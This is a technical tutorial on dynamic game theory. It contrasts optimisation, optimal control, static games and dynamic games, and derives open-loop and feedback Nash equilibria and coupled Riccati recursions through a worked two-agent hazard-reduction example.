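# Dynamic games and multi-agent safety: how differential and discrete-time games differ from optimisation and optimal control

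## How do optimisation, optimal control, static games and dynamic games differ?

Dynamic game theory is the mathematical study of several decision-makers who act over time on a shared system, each with its own objective. These decision-makers are called agents, or "players" in the older literature. Two cars merging into one lane are in a dynamic game, and so are countries whose emissions collect in the same atmosphere. What each agent does now changes the situation all of them face next. Economists use the theory to study pollution, resource extraction and competition between firms. Engineers use it to design controllers that work despite disturbances, opponents or other machines.

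Tamer Başar and Geert Jan Olsder, whose *Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory* (1982) is still the standard textbook, place the subject in a two-by-two classification:

| | One decision | Decisions over time |
|---|---|---|
| **One agent** | Optimisation | Optimal control |
| **Several agents** | Static game | Dynamic game |

Optimisation seeks the choice that minimises a given cost function. Optimal control adds time, so an agent steers a changing system, such as a rocket, and its early actions affect what later ones can achieve. A static game instead adds other agents, so each agent's cost also depends on the others' choices. A dynamic game adds both time and other agents, and the two interact because an agent that acts repeatedly can respond to what the others have done and expect them to respond to it.

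Sources define "static" differently. *Operational Research* (2023), a survey of that field, defines a static game as one in which each agent acts only once. In an interview with Zhang (2019), *Challenges and opportunities facing game theory and control*, Başar instead calls a game static if the agents have only the information they all shared at the outset and learn nothing of one another's actions. On his definition, a game in which each agent acts once can be dynamic if one agent sees the other's action before choosing its own, and a game with many actions can be static if every agent fixes a complete plan at the start. Similarly, Starr (1969), in *Nonzero-Sum Differential Games*, notes that one can treat even a continuous-time game as a static game in which each agent picks a whole function of time. Counting actions is good enough for sorting examples into the table, but Başar's definition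 is closer to what makes the bottom right-hand box difficult.

The theory began in the early 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a military-sponsored American research organisation. Rufus Isaacs studied pursuit and evasion there while his colleague Richard Bellman developed dynamic programming, a method that solves a multi-stage decision problem by working backwards from the last stage. According to Başar in the interview, Isaacs had a version of Bellman's central principle at about the same time, in a form that also covered opponents. But Isaacs's work was secret, and little of it was openly published before his book *Differential Games* in 1965. His games were zero-sum, meaning that one agent's gain is the other's loss. In two 1969 papers, Alan Starr and Yu-Chi Ho at Harvard extended the theory to general-sum games, in which interests may partly agree. Marwan Simaan and Jose Cruz followed in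 1973 with a paper on games in which a leader commits first. Başar (2026), in *Half-a-Century Evolution of Dynamic Game Theory*, credits these three papers with starting the modern development of the field.

### One agent

We can compare the four kinds of problem using a small example that can be solved by hand. Let x be the size of a hazard, such as the amount of toxic gas in a building, with an initial value of 1. An agent's action u adds to x, so a negative action reduces the hazard. The agent tries to minimise the square of the final hazard plus the sum of the squares of its own actions, which represent its effort.

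The hazard x is the state of this system. Starr defines a state as the variables whose values at any time are enough to predict the system's future, given the future actions. The cost, J, is what the agent tries to minimise.

With one agent and one step, the final hazard is 1 + u and the cost is

J = (1 + u)² + u².

The cost is lowest where its slope is zero, so 2(1 + u) + 2u = 0 and u = −1/2. Half of the hazard remains, and the cost is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. The agent stops there because a little more effort would add as much to the cost as the smaller hazard would remove.

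Now give the same agent two steps. Write x(0) = 1 for the initial hazard, so that x(1) = x(0) + u(0) and x(2) = x(1) + u(1), with cost

J = x(2)² + u(0)² + u(1)².

Setting both slopes to zero gives u(0) = −x(2) and u(1) = −x(2). The two actions are equal, so x(2) = 1 − 2x(2) and the final hazard is 1/3. Each action is −1/3, and the objective value is 3 × 1/9 = 1/3. This is lower than in the one-step problem because squaring penalises one large action more than two small ones with the same total.

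Working backwards from the last step gives the same answer and introduces the notion of a strategy, which is a rule that turns what an agent knows at each moment into an action. For any hazard x(1), the agent's last step is a rescaled version of the one-step problem, so its best action is −x(1)/2 and its remaining cost is x(1)²/2. At the first step it therefore minimises (1 + u(0))²/2 + u(0)², which gives u(0) = −1/3. The hazard falls to 2/3, and the rule gives −1/3 for the second step, as before.

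So a plan made at the start (an open-loop strategy) and a rule that bases each action on the current state (a feedback strategy) lead to the same actions and the same cost. *A Crash Course in Differential Games and Applications* (de Zeeuw, 2024) explains that this holds for optimal control problems without uncertainty. The two strategies lead to different results if the state changes unexpectedly. If a leak raised the hazard to 0.9 after the first step, the plan would still prescribe −1/3 and lead to a remaining cost of about 0.43, whereas the rule would prescribe −0.45 and lead to 0.405.

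### Several agents, one decision

Put two agents in front of the same hazard and let each act once, at the same moment. The final hazard is x = 1 + u₁ + u₂, and the costs are

J₁ = x² + u₁² and J₂ = x² + u₂².

Each agent's cost includes the whole of the remaining hazard but only its own effort. Agent 1 can no longer simply minimise its cost, because J₁ depends on u₂, which it does not control. It can instead find its best response, the action that minimises its cost for a given action by agent 2. This is u₁ = −(1 + u₂)/2. If agent 2 does nothing, agent 1 should choose u₁ = −1/2, as it would alone. Agent 1 should do less as agent 2 does more.

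A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies from which no agent can lower its own cost by changing only its own strategy, so each agent's strategy is a best response to the others'. Starr represents each agent's best responses as a curve in the plane of u₁ and u₂, and the equilibrium lies where the two curves cross. In the hazard example the curves are straight lines that cross once, at u₁ = u₂ = −1/3. If both agents start at −1/2 and each repeatedly chooses its best response to the other's last action, their actions move to −1/4, then −3/8, then −5/16, and converge to −1/3. At the equilibrium, a third of the hazard remains and each agent's cost is 1/9 + 1/9 = 2/9.

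Starr warns that even convex, well-behaved costs do not guarantee that the best-response lines cross. Suppose agent 1 wants to match agent 2's number, and agent 2 wants its number to be exactly one higher than agent 1's. Both costs can be simple squares, but the best-response lines are parallel, so no equilibrium exists.

He also cautions against calling a Nash equilibrium "optimal", since the agents can almost always do better together. If the agents in this example minimise the sum of their costs, 2x² + u₁² + u₂², each slope condition becomes uᵢ = −2x. Then x = 1 − 4x, so the remaining hazard is x = 1/5 and each agent's action is uᵢ = −2/5. Each agent's cost is 1/25 + 4/25 = 1/5, which is less than the 2/9 at the Nash equilibrium.

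| Shared-hazard example, starting from x = 1 | Each action | Hazard left | Cost to each agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One agent, one step | −1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| One agent, two steps | −1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two agents, one step, Nash equilibrium | −1/3 | 1/3 | 2/9 |
| Two agents, one step, joint optimum | −2/5 | 1/5 | 1/5 |

The last two rows differ because neither agent counts the benefit of its effort to the other. If agent 1 adds 0.03 to its effort at the equilibrium, its own cost rises by only about 0.002, because it started at the minimum of its own cost curve, while agent 2's cost falls by about 0.019. Agent 1 has no reason to make the extra effort because it receives none of that saving, and agent 2 is in the same position.

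Just telling the agents where the joint optimum is does not help either. If agent 2 acts by −2/5, agent 1's best response is −3/10, which leaves a hazard of 3/10. Agent 1's loss is then 0.18 instead of 0.20, and agent 2's is 0.25. Starr's version of the prisoners' dilemma has the same structure. Two prisoners serve two years each if both keep silent and five each if both talk, yet each does better by talking, whatever the other does. To reach the better outcome, the agents need a way to make an agreement binding.

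An agreement also has to settle how much each agent does. The joint optimum above weights both costs equally, but other weights are possible. Engwerda and Reddy (2011), in *A Positioning of Cooperative Differential Games*, state that any choice of actions that minimises a positively weighted sum of the costs is Pareto efficient, meaning that no other choice would make one agent better off without making another worse off. A Pareto-efficient plan may still be unacceptable to one of the agents. If agent 1's cost counts double, the minimum is at −3/11 for agent 1 and −6/11 for agent 2. Agent 1's cost is then about 0.11 and agent 2's is about 0.33, well above the 0.22 that agent 2 would incur with no agreement. Bressan (2011), in *Noncooperative Differential Games*, notes that a joint plan will in general require a side payment to the agent who does worse under it. The equal-weight solution here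 needs none, but only because the two agents are identical.

### What specifies a dynamic game

With several agents and several steps, more has to be pinned down before the question "what should each agent do?" has an answer. Hungerländer (2008), in *Discrete-Time Dynamic Noncooperative Game Theory*, works from Başar and Olsder's definition and lists eleven mathematical objects. Neck (2005), in *Dynamic Games*, has a shorter list from the same source. Both come down to six things:

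1. The agents, i = 1, …, n.
2. The time over which they act: steps t = 0, 1, …, T − 1 in a discrete-time game, or an interval from 0 to T in continuous time. A continuous-time game whose state follows a differential equation is a differential game.
3. The dynamics, which determine how the state changes. In discrete time, x(t+1) = f(t, x(t), u₁(t), …, uₙ(t)), with a given initial state x(0) and a set of permissible actions for each agent.
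4. The information pattern, ηᵢ(t), which states what agent i knows at time t. It might be only the initial state, or the current state, or every state so far, or a noisy or delayed measurement.
5. The costs. Usually agent i's cost Jᵢ is a sum, over all the steps, of terms that depend on the state and on everybody's actions.
6. The solution concept, i.e. the property that makes a set of strategies count as an answer. Nash equilibrium is one such concept.

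Agent i's strategy γᵢ then assigns an action to each thing it might know: uᵢ(t) = γᵢ(t, ηᵢ(t)). Once every agent has a strategy, the dynamics generate the path of the state, and with it all the costs. One can therefore write each cost as a function of the strategies alone. Write γ₋ᵢ for the strategies of everyone except i. Agent i's best response to γ₋ᵢ is the strategy that minimises Jᵢ(γᵢ, γ₋ᵢ), and the strategies γ₁*, …, γₙ* form a Nash equilibrium if, for every agent i and every strategy γᵢ open to it,

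Jᵢ(γᵢ*, γ₋ᵢ*) ≤ Jᵢ(γᵢ, γ₋ᵢ*).

Because the inequality compares strategies, an agent considering a change has to account for how the others' rules would react to the new path of the state, not just how its cost would change if their actions stayed the same. In a one-step game with simultaneous actions, a strategy is just an action, so the distinction disappears.

When n = 1, the inequality means only that γ₁* minimises J₁. *Approximate Solutions to a Class of Reachability Games* (2020) states that with a single agent, a Nash equilibrium is precisely a globally optimal strategy. Optimal control is in this sense a one-agent dynamic game, and items 4 and 6 on the list hardly need attention until there is a second agent.

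Papers in the field use different terms. *The maximum principle for discrete-time control systems and applications to dynamic games* (2026), for instance, uses "strategy" to mean a sequence of actions, one for each time, which we called an open-loop strategy above. Its agents also maximise payoffs, where others minimise costs. That difference is only a change of sign, but confusing a sequence of actions with a rule for choosing them can change the answer.

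### Teams and repeated games

A problem with several decision-makers is not always a game. If they all have the same cost function, they form a team, and Starr treats their problem as a single minimisation, assuming that they all have the same information. This assumption matters because no single controller could carry out the solution when team members know different things and cannot pool their knowledge. Neck therefore classifies the problems of teams of this kind as decentralised control, separate from both one-agent control and games.

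Games with a common objective can also have bad equilibria. Suppose two agents want to meet, and each chooses one of two doors. Each agent's loss is 0 if they meet at the left door, 1 if they meet at the right, and 5 if they miss each other. Meeting at the right door is a Nash equilibrium because neither agent can reduce its loss by switching alone, although both would prefer to meet at the left.

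Some games in which the agents have different costs still behave like teams. Başar describes a method, which he dates to 1974, of transforming each agent's cost without changing its incentives until all the costs are identical. The idea is close to what game theorists now call a potential game. The one-step hazard game is an easy example. Adding u₂² to J₁ leaves agent 1's best responses unchanged, because agent 1 has no influence on u₂, and the same holds for agent 2 when u₁² is added to J₂. Both agents now have the cost x² + u₁² + u₂², which is minimised when each action is −1/3, the Nash equilibrium. The lone agent with two steps had to minimise the same cost, which is why the second and third rows of the table contain the same actions. The lone agent is right to count the remaining hazard once, because it suffers it once, but the two agents in the game suffer it twice between them and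 in equilibrium still act as if it were suffered once.

The trick depends on agent 1 having no influence on u₂. It would fail if agent 2 could observe and adjust to something agent 1 had done.

In a repeated game, the agents play the same game again and again, and the past matters only because they remember it or because their strategies refer to it. In a dynamic game with a state, past actions change the game itself. Two agents who face a fresh hazard of size 1 every day are in a repeated game, but if yesterday's remaining hazard carries over, they are in a dynamic game with a state. A second round that starts from 1/3 then has costs one-ninth the size, and an agent that looks ahead will take this into account in the first round. De Zeeuw describes a trade-off between the two kinds of model. Repeated games allow a more sophisticated treatment of how agents reward and punish one another,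 while differential games use simple equilibrium concepts but a more sophisticated model of the changing environment. He writes that economists long preferred repeated games and came round to differential games because so much of what they study is a stock (of capital, fish, pollution or knowledge) that today's actions build up or run down.

### What "optimal play" takes for granted

To say that an agent plays optimally in a game is to assume a good deal about what it knows.

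An agent in a game has to know the other agents' costs as well as its own. Starr assumes throughout that every agent knows its rivals' cost criteria, and the hazard example shows why this is needed. Suppose the weight on agent 2's effort doubles, so that J₂ = x² + 2u₂². In the new equilibrium, agent 2's action is −1/5, and agent 1's action moves from −1/3 to −2/5 even though its own cost function has not changed. In optimisation, the only cost function an agent needs to know is its own.

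The agents must also know the dynamics, and the information pattern must be stated. Engwerda and Reddy describe the two usual patterns. Under open-loop information, all the agents know the future dynamics and costs from the start, choose their actions for the whole period, and submit their plans to an authority that enforces them. Under feedback information, they have the same knowledge and also see the current state at every stage. Engwerda and Reddy think feedback is much more realistic in most cases, and this seems right, since such an authority is rare. A single agent could ignore the difference, but with two agents and two steps, the equilibrium depends on whether the agents see the hazard after the first step. Starr lists further possibilities, including noisy measurements, measurements at intervals, and agents that have to infer one another's costs during play, but sets them aside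 as too hard for the time.

The last assumption is a belief about how the others choose. The equilibrium action of −1/3 is agent 1's best choice if agent 2 also plays −1/3. If agent 2 does nothing instead, agent 1's cost is 5/9, when it could have been 1/2 had agent 1 acted as though it were alone. Starr advises an agent to play its Nash strategy if it believes the others will play theirs, but says that an agent unsure of how the others will choose may prefer to minimise its cost against the worst they could do. He finds this worst-case approach too pessimistic for general-sum games, because agents with costs of their own are unlikely to pick the actions that hurt someone else most. The approach also gives no guidance when agent 2's actions are unlimited, because agent 2 could then make the hazard as large as it liked, and agent 1's worst-case cost would be infinite whatever agent 1 did.

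## How are the methods of optimal control extended to several agents?

An agent that knew the others' equilibrium strategies would face an ordinary optimal control problem, because the others' behaviour would be part of the system it controls. Starr therefore solves each agent's control problem in terms of the others' unknown strategies, then looks for strategies that are consistent with one another. In this way, any method for one agent suggests a method for several. Control theory has two main methods, which agree when there is one agent but usually lead to different equilibria when there are more.

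### Two methods for one agent

The maximum principle, which Lev Pontryagin and his colleagues set out in a 1962 book, finds a plan. It introduces a second variable alongside the state, the costate λ, which is the price of a small change in the state. In the hazard problem, λ(t) is the amount by which the agent's remaining cost would rise per unit of extra hazard at time t. Given these prices, the agent can choose each action separately, by minimising the Hamiltonian

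H = g(t, x(t), u(t)) + λ(t+1) f(t, x(t), u(t)).

Here g is the cost at step t and f is the next state, so the second term is the next state multiplied by its price. (The name "maximum principle" comes from versions that maximise.) The prices are calculated backwards in time using λ(t) = ∂H/∂x(t), starting from the last price, which is the slope of the final cost. In de Zeeuw's example of a country whose production pollutes, the costate gives the tax on emissions that would make the optimal plan worthwhile for producers.

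For the one-agent, two-step hazard problem, H = u(t)² + λ(t+1)(x(t) + u(t)). Since ∂H/∂x(t) = λ(t+1), the costate λ is the same at every time, because hazard added at any step remains until the end. The penalty on the final hazard is x(2)², so λ = 2x(2). Setting ∂H/∂u(t) to zero gives u(t) = −λ(t+1)/2 = −x(2) at both steps. These are the conditions we solved in the previous section, so the final hazard is again 1/3, both actions are −1/3, and the costate is 2/3.

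We know the state at the start, but the costate is specified only at the end, where it depends on a final state we have yet to find. This is a two-point boundary-value problem, and it was easy to solve here only because the costate was constant.

Bellman's dynamic programming instead finds a rule. It uses the value function V(t, x), the lowest cost the agent can achieve from state x at time t, which satisfies

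V(t, x) = min over u of [g(t, x, u) + V(t+1, f(t, x, u))].

The earlier backward calculation was an example of this, with V(2, x) = x², V(1, x) = x²/2 and V(0, x) = x²/3. Its rules, u = −x/3 and then u = −x/2, give the same two actions from x = 1 and also apply to every other initial hazard. Lambertini explains in *Differential Games in Industrial Economics* that dynamic programming solves a whole family of control problems at once.

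The two methods are linked because the costate is the slope of the value function along the optimal path. The hazard takes the values 1, 2/3 and 1/3, where the value functions x²/3, x²/2 and x², respectively, all have slope 2/3. De Zeeuw derives this link in continuous time for value functions that are smooth enough.

The rule and the plan give the same actions because a single agent that faces no uncertainty can work out at the start that the hazard will be 2/3 after one step, apply its rule to that number and record the result as a plan. Agents who know the equilibrium of a game without uncertainty can also predict its path. But an agent considering a different action must also ask whether the others would notice and respond.

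### When every agent follows a plan

Suppose first that they would not, because each agent has fixed its plan at the start. In continuous time, let the state follow dx/dt = f(x, t, u₁, …, u_N), and let agent i's cost be a final cost Kᵢ(x(T)) plus the integral of a running cost Lᵢ. Each agent then has its own costate and its own Hamiltonian,

Hᵢ = Lᵢ + λᵢ f.

The maximum principle applied to each agent gives, for i = 1, …, N,

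- dx/dt = f, with x(0) given;
- dλᵢ/dt = −∂Hᵢ/∂x, with λᵢ(T) = ∂Kᵢ/∂x at the final state;
- ∂Hᵢ/∂uᵢ = 0.

These are N boundary-value problems coupled through the shared state. For a state with n components, Starr counts n equations with known starting values and nN with conditions at the end, compared with n of each for a single agent. A solution is an open-loop Nash equilibrium if each agent's actions minimise its cost, given the others' plans. Hungerländer gives convexity conditions under which any solution of the discrete-time equations is such an equilibrium.

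The last condition involves only agent i's own action. For another agent j, ∂Hᵢ/∂uⱼ is generally not zero, so agent i would usually like agent j to act differently. Under open-loop play this does not affect agent i's calculation, because agent j's plan is fixed.

With two agents and two steps, the hazard equations are almost the same as before. Each agent's costate is again 2x(2), and each of the four actions is −x(2). Hence x(2) = 1 − 4x(2), which gives x(2) = 1/5, and every action is −1/5.

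Lambertini warns that a costate in a differential game is not in general a correct measure of the shadow price. In the hazard example, agent 1's open-loop costate is 2/5, which is the rate at which its cost would rise with the initial hazard if agent 2 kept to the plan it had made for a hazard of 1. But if both agents knew from the outset that the hazard was larger, agent 2 would plan to do more. Each agent's equilibrium cost from an initial hazard x is 3x²/25, so it rises at a rate of only 6/25 at x = 1. This gap does not arise with one agent, because there is no other agent whose plan can change.

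### When every agent follows a rule

If the other agents use feedback strategies γⱼ(x, t), agent i has to count their reactions. A small change in the state now affects agent i's cost directly and also by changing what everybody else does. Starr's costate equation becomes

dλᵢ/dt = −∂Hᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ≠ᵢ (∂Hᵢ/∂uⱼ)(∂γⱼ/∂x).

The sum distinguishes the two kinds of equilibrium. In each term, the second factor, the derivative of agent j's strategy with respect to the state, measures how strongly agent j reacts to a change in the state. The first factor measures how much that reaction affects agent i. Agent i's own reaction does not appear because ∂Hᵢ/∂uᵢ = 0, so a small change in its own action has no first-order effect on Hᵢ.

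Starr identifies three cases in which the sum is zero. With one agent, there is no other agent to react. Under open-loop play, ∂γⱼ/∂x is zero. In a two-agent zero-sum game, the other agent chooses the action that is worst for agent i, so ∂Hᵢ/∂uⱼ is zero. In any other game, he expects the open-loop and feedback solutions to differ whenever the sum is not zero.

As a way of computing an equilibrium, this equation is almost useless, in Starr's view. To find agent i's prices we need the slopes of the other agents' strategies, which are unknown functions of the state, and finding those requires the other agents' prices. He therefore prefers value functions. Let Vᵢ(x, t) be agent i's cost from state x at time t when all agents use their equilibrium strategies. These functions satisfy the coupled Hamilton–Jacobi–Bellman equations

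−∂Vᵢ/∂t = min over uᵢ of [Lᵢ + (∂Vᵢ/∂x) f], with Vᵢ(x, T) = Kᵢ(x),

where every other agent's action inside the brackets is γⱼ(x, t). There is one equation for each agent, and agent i's strategy is the action that achieves the minimum.

The equation still contains the extra term implicitly. Since the equation holds at every state, we can differentiate it with respect to x. The strategies inside the brackets depend on x, so their derivatives appear, and following ∂Vᵢ/∂x along the path gives Starr's costate equation, including the sum. The two equilibria therefore differ because they allow the agents different kinds of strategies, and either method can in principle handle both kinds. De Zeeuw notes that the maximum principle can also work with strategies that depend on the state, although authors usually apply it to plans.

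In discrete time, the same idea gives one static game per stage. Hungerländer states the condition, from Başar and Olsder, that strategies form a feedback Nash equilibrium if and only if there are value functions satisfying

Vᵢ(t, x) = min over uᵢ of [gᵢ(t, x, u₁, …, u_N) + Vᵢ(t+1, f(t, x, u₁, …, u_N))],

again with every other agent's action set to γⱼ(t, x). At the last stage of the two-agent hazard game, the agents face the one-step game of the previous section, scaled by the current hazard. Each acts by −x/3 and incurs a cost of 2x²/9. At the first stage they therefore play another one-step game, in which the hazard they leave behind has a weight of 2/9 where it previously had a weight of 1.

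The agents solve a static game at every possible state, so their strategies form an equilibrium from every state, including states that play never reaches. Game theorists call such strategies subgame-perfect.

*Interleaved Information Structures in Dynamic Games* (Janani S K, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) expresses the difference between open-loop and feedback equilibria as a difference in constraints. In the open-loop equilibrium, each agent solves a single optimisation problem in which the others' whole sequences of actions are fixed. In the feedback equilibrium, each agent solves a new problem at every step. The others' future actions are variables in this problem, and constraints tie them to the future states according to the others' strategies. These constraints start at the next step because all agents act simultaneously at the current one, so an agent can influence the others' later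 actions but not their current ones.

In optimal control, the value function is the lowest achievable cost, so there can be only one. In a game, each agent's value function depends on the equilibrium, and Starr points out that a game with several feedback equilibria has a different set of value functions for each equilibrium.

Bressan, in *Noncooperative Differential Games*, shows that when the state has more than one dimension, the coupled Hamilton–Jacobi equations are also generically ill posed, so a tiny change in the final costs can change the solution drastically. He gives this as the reason why work on feedback solutions has concentrated on games with linear dynamics and quadratic costs. Such games are a natural approximation to more realistic ones, but *Stability of Feedback Solutions for Infinite Horizon Noncooperative Differential Games* reports that earlier work gave a "largely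 negative" answer to whether a linear-quadratic game over a finite period still has a feedback equilibrium close to the original one after small nonlinear terms are added. An exact solution of the simplified game may therefore be a poor guide to the real one, and algorithms for nonlinear games have to deal with this.

### The linear-quadratic case

In a linear-quadratic game, the value functions are quadratic in the state, so we only have to find their coefficients. Let the dynamics and costs be

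x(t+1) = A x(t) + Σⱼ Bⱼ uⱼ(t),

Jᵢ = x(T)ᵀQᵢ(T)x(T) + Σₜ [x(t)ᵀQᵢ(t)x(t) + uᵢ(t)ᵀRᵢuᵢ(t)],

where the second sum runs from t = 0 to T − 1. The capital letters on the right are matrices and ᵀ marks a transpose, but a reader can follow the derivation by treating them all as ordinary numbers and ignoring the ᵀ. In the hazard game, A, Bⱼ, Rᵢ and Qᵢ(T) are all 1, and Qᵢ(t) is 0 before the end.

**Feedback equilibrium.** Suppose that agent i's value function at the next step is xᵀPᵢ(t+1)x. At time t, agent i then minimises uᵢᵀRᵢuᵢ + x(t+1)ᵀPᵢ(t+1)x(t+1), taking the others' current actions as given. Setting the slope to zero yields

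Rᵢuᵢ(t) + BᵢᵀPᵢ(t+1)x(t+1) = 0.

We look for rules of the form uᵢ(t) = −Kᵢ(t)x(t), where Kᵢ is called the gain. When all the agents use such rules, the state moves according to x(t+1) = F(t)x(t), with F(t) = A − Σⱼ BⱼKⱼ(t). The condition becomes

RᵢKᵢ(t) = BᵢᵀPᵢ(t+1)F(t).

There is one such equation per agent, and every agent's gain appears in all of them through F(t), so we have to solve them together. They are linear in the gains. Putting the rules back into the cost gives the coefficients one step earlier:

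Pᵢ(t) = Qᵢ(t) + Kᵢ(t)ᵀRᵢKᵢ(t) + F(t)ᵀPᵢ(t+1)F(t), starting from Pᵢ(T) = Qᵢ(T).

This is a coupled Riccati recursion. We work backwards from the last step, alternately solving for the gains and updating the coefficients, and then run the dynamics forwards from x(0).

**Open-loop equilibrium.** Here we look for costates of the form λᵢ(t) = 2Mᵢ(t)x(t). Setting ∂Hᵢ/∂uᵢ to zero gives the same condition as before, with Mᵢ in place of Pᵢ:

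Rᵢuᵢ(t) + BᵢᵀMᵢ(t+1)x(t+1) = 0.

Solving this for each action and substituting into the dynamics gives x(t+1) = Φ(t)x(t), where

Φ(t) = [I + Σⱼ BⱼRⱼ⁻¹BⱼᵀMⱼ(t+1)]⁻¹A

and I is the identity matrix, or simply 1 if the state is a single number. The costate equation, λᵢ(t) = 2Qᵢ(t)x(t) + Aᵀλᵢ(t+1), then becomes

Mᵢ(t) = Qᵢ(t) + AᵀMᵢ(t+1)Φ(t), starting from Mᵢ(T) = Qᵢ(T).

Hungerländer derives both recursions for a broader class of games, in which the agents may also have target values for the state and the actions.

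The two look quite different, but we can use the equation for the gains to rewrite the feedback recursion as

Pᵢ(t) = Qᵢ(t) + [A − Σⱼ≠ᵢ BⱼKⱼ(t)]ᵀPᵢ(t+1)F(t).

F(t) depends on the Pⱼ in the same way as Φ(t) depends on the Mⱼ, so the recursions differ only in the sum over the other agents. Agent j's rule is −Kⱼ(t)x, and its derivative with respect to the state is −Kⱼ(t), so the sum is the discrete-time form of Starr's extra term. With one agent the sum is empty, and both recursions give the coefficients 1, 1/2 and 1/3 found earlier. In the two-agent hazard game, the coefficient one step before the end is 1/3 without the term and 2/9 with it. The actions are therefore −1/5 and −1/5 in the open-loop equilibrium, but −2/13 and −3/13 in the feedback equilibrium.

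Pᵢ is also symmetric because it describes a cost, whereas Mᵢ only maps a state to a costate and need not be symmetric when there are several agents. *Linear Quadratic Stochastic Two-Person Nonzero-Sum Differential Games* (Sun and Yong, 2016) shows the same difference in continuous time with random disturbances. The Riccati equations are symmetric for closed-loop equilibria and non-symmetric for the feedback form of open-loop equilibria, where that form exists. The paper also shows that in the one-agent problem the two solutions coincide when both exist.

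### One solution, none or several

For one agent, Hungerländer gives conditions under which a discrete-time linear-quadratic problem with a fixed number of steps has exactly one solution. The state costs must never be negative (Q ≥ 0), and every non-zero action must have a positive cost (R > 0). The matrix R + BᵀPB is then always invertible, so the equation (R + BᵀPB)K = BᵀPA determines a unique gain K.

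In a game, the same conditions ensure only that each agent has a unique best response to the others. They do not ensure that the best responses meet. Suppose two countries have arsenals a and b, and each wants its own to be twice the size of the other's. They act once, changing the arsenals by u₁ and u₂, and their costs are

J₁ = (a + u₁ − 2(b + u₂))² + u₁² and J₂ = (b + u₂ − 2(a + u₁))² + u₂².

Both costs satisfy the standard conditions. But if both arsenals start at 1, country 1's best response is u₁ = u₂ + 1/2 and country 2's is u₂ = u₁ + 1/2. Each wants to add more than the other, so there is no equilibrium. If both start at 0, each country's best response is to match the other's action, so any equal pair of actions is an equilibrium.

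A game therefore needs a further test at each step. For feedback play, *Bridging Finite and Infinite-Horizon Nash Equilibria in Linear Quadratic Games* (2025), again following Başar and Olsder, states that the equilibrium is unique if and only if the linear equations for the gains have a unique solution at every step, which we can check during the backward calculation. *On finite-horizon approximation of an infinite-horizon feedback Nash equilibrium* (2025) explains that if the relevant matrix has an inverse each time, we only need to solve T sets of linear equations, one per step, to find the equilibrium. For open-loop play, Hungerländer's condition is that the matrix in square brackets in the formula for Φ(t) has an inverse at every step. The two tests use different matrices, so passing one does not guarantee passing the other. The hazard game passes both for any number of steps, because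 its state is a single number and the quantity we need to invert is always at least 1.

Over an infinite horizon there is no last step to start from, so we look for coefficients that the recursion leaves unchanged. There may be more than one set. For one agent, Lambertini notes that the Bellman equation of a linear-quadratic problem has two solutions, one of them stable. With more agents, the number of solutions can grow quickly, even if the state is one-dimensional. Cavalagli, Bemporad and Zanon (2026), in *Characterization and Computation of Feedback Nash Equilibria*, study such games with discounting, where later costs count for less. For N identical agents, they derive conditions under which as many as 2ᴺ − 2 feedback equilibria exist, or six for three agents. They also find that some equilibria with finite costs fail to stabilise the system, because the state can keep growing if discounting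 shrinks the later costs fast enough. A finite cost therefore does not show that the agents have the hazard under control.

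## How does what each agent observes change the outcome?

The two-agent hazard game has one equilibrium when the agents follow fixed plans and a different one when they follow rules that base their actions on the current state. An agent can follow such a rule only if it can observe that state, so the outcome depends on the information pattern, meaning what each agent observes and when.

### The main information patterns

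Five patterns cover most of the theory. In all of them, every agent knows the dynamics, everybody's costs and its own past actions.

| Pattern | What agent i knows at time t | At the second step of the hazard game |
|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | x(0) | The initial hazard |
| Feedback | x(t) | The hazard left after the first step |
| Memory of past states | x(0), …, x(t) | Both of these |
| Delayed by d steps | x(0), …, x(t − d) | With d = 1, only the initial hazard |
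| Private noisy observation | yᵢ(0), …, yᵢ(t), its own inexact measurements | Two readings from its own detector |

A lone agent that sees the current state gains nothing from remembering earlier ones. In a game, memory lets agents base their actions on how the current state came about, which can give the same game many equilibria. *Prices of Anarchy, Information, and Cooperation in Differential Games* (Başar and Zhu, 2011) therefore leaves memory out of its comparisons. It also calls the feedback pattern "closed-loop", a term that other authors reserve for the pattern with memory.

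A delay in observing the state moves a game from feedback towards open-loop play. If the agents in the two-step hazard game learn the state one step late, they see the result of their first actions only after taking their second, so the open-loop equilibrium applies.

In the first four patterns, all the agents know the same things about the state. Private observations give them different information, which makes the problem much harder.

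### Two agents and two steps

The hazard starts at 1, and each agent's loss is the square of the final hazard plus the squares of its own two actions. The recursions in the previous section gave the equilibrium actions. At the joint optimum, every action is again −2 times the final hazard x(2), so x(2) = 1 − 8x(2) and 1/9 of the hazard remains.

| Two agents, two steps | First action | Second action | Hazard left | Cost to each agent |
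|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint optimum | −2/9 | −2/9 | 1/9 | 1/9 ≈ 0.111 |
| Open-loop equilibrium | −1/5 | −1/5 | 1/5 | 3/25 = 0.120 |
| Feedback equilibrium | −2/13 | −3/13 | 3/13 | 22/169 ≈ 0.130 |

Agents who can see the hazard after the first step leave more of it behind and pay more than agents who cannot.

To see why, suppose agent 1 removes an extra 0.03 at the first step. If agent 2 follows a fixed plan, the final hazard falls by the full 0.03. If agent 2 follows its feedback rule, it removes a third of whatever hazard it sees, so it removes 0.01 less, and agent 1's extra effort lowers the final hazard by only 0.02. (Agent 1 may also adjust its own second action, but that action was already at its best value, so a small change in it makes almost no difference to agent 1's cost.) Early effort is therefore worth two-thirds as much to agent 1 as under fixed plans, but its cost is the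 same. The same reasoning applies to agent 2, so each agent does less at the first step because it expects the other to make up part of the shortfall at the second.

The open-loop actions are no longer an equilibrium once the agents can observe the hazard before the second step. Suppose both intend to remove 0.2 at the first step, but agent 1 removes only 0.145. Both then observe a hazard of 0.655 instead of 0.6, and each removes 0.218. Agent 1's cost falls from 0.120 to 0.116, while agent 2's rises to 0.135. If agent 2 had been bound to its original plan, removing only 0.145 would have raised agent 1's cost to 0.124, even with the best possible second action. Both agents have this incentive to remove less at the first step, so each ends up with a cost of 0.130. Both would have lower costs if the gauge stopped working after the first reading and both knew it had.

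The loss grows with the number of steps because agents have more chances to react to early effort and offset it. With ten steps, each agent's cost is 0.0244 at the joint optimum, 0.0249 in the open-loop equilibrium, where agents follow fixed plans, and 0.0311 in the feedback equilibrium, where they observe the hazard and react to it. The open-loop cost is about 2% above the joint optimum, and the feedback cost is about a quarter above the open-loop cost.

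### When observation helps

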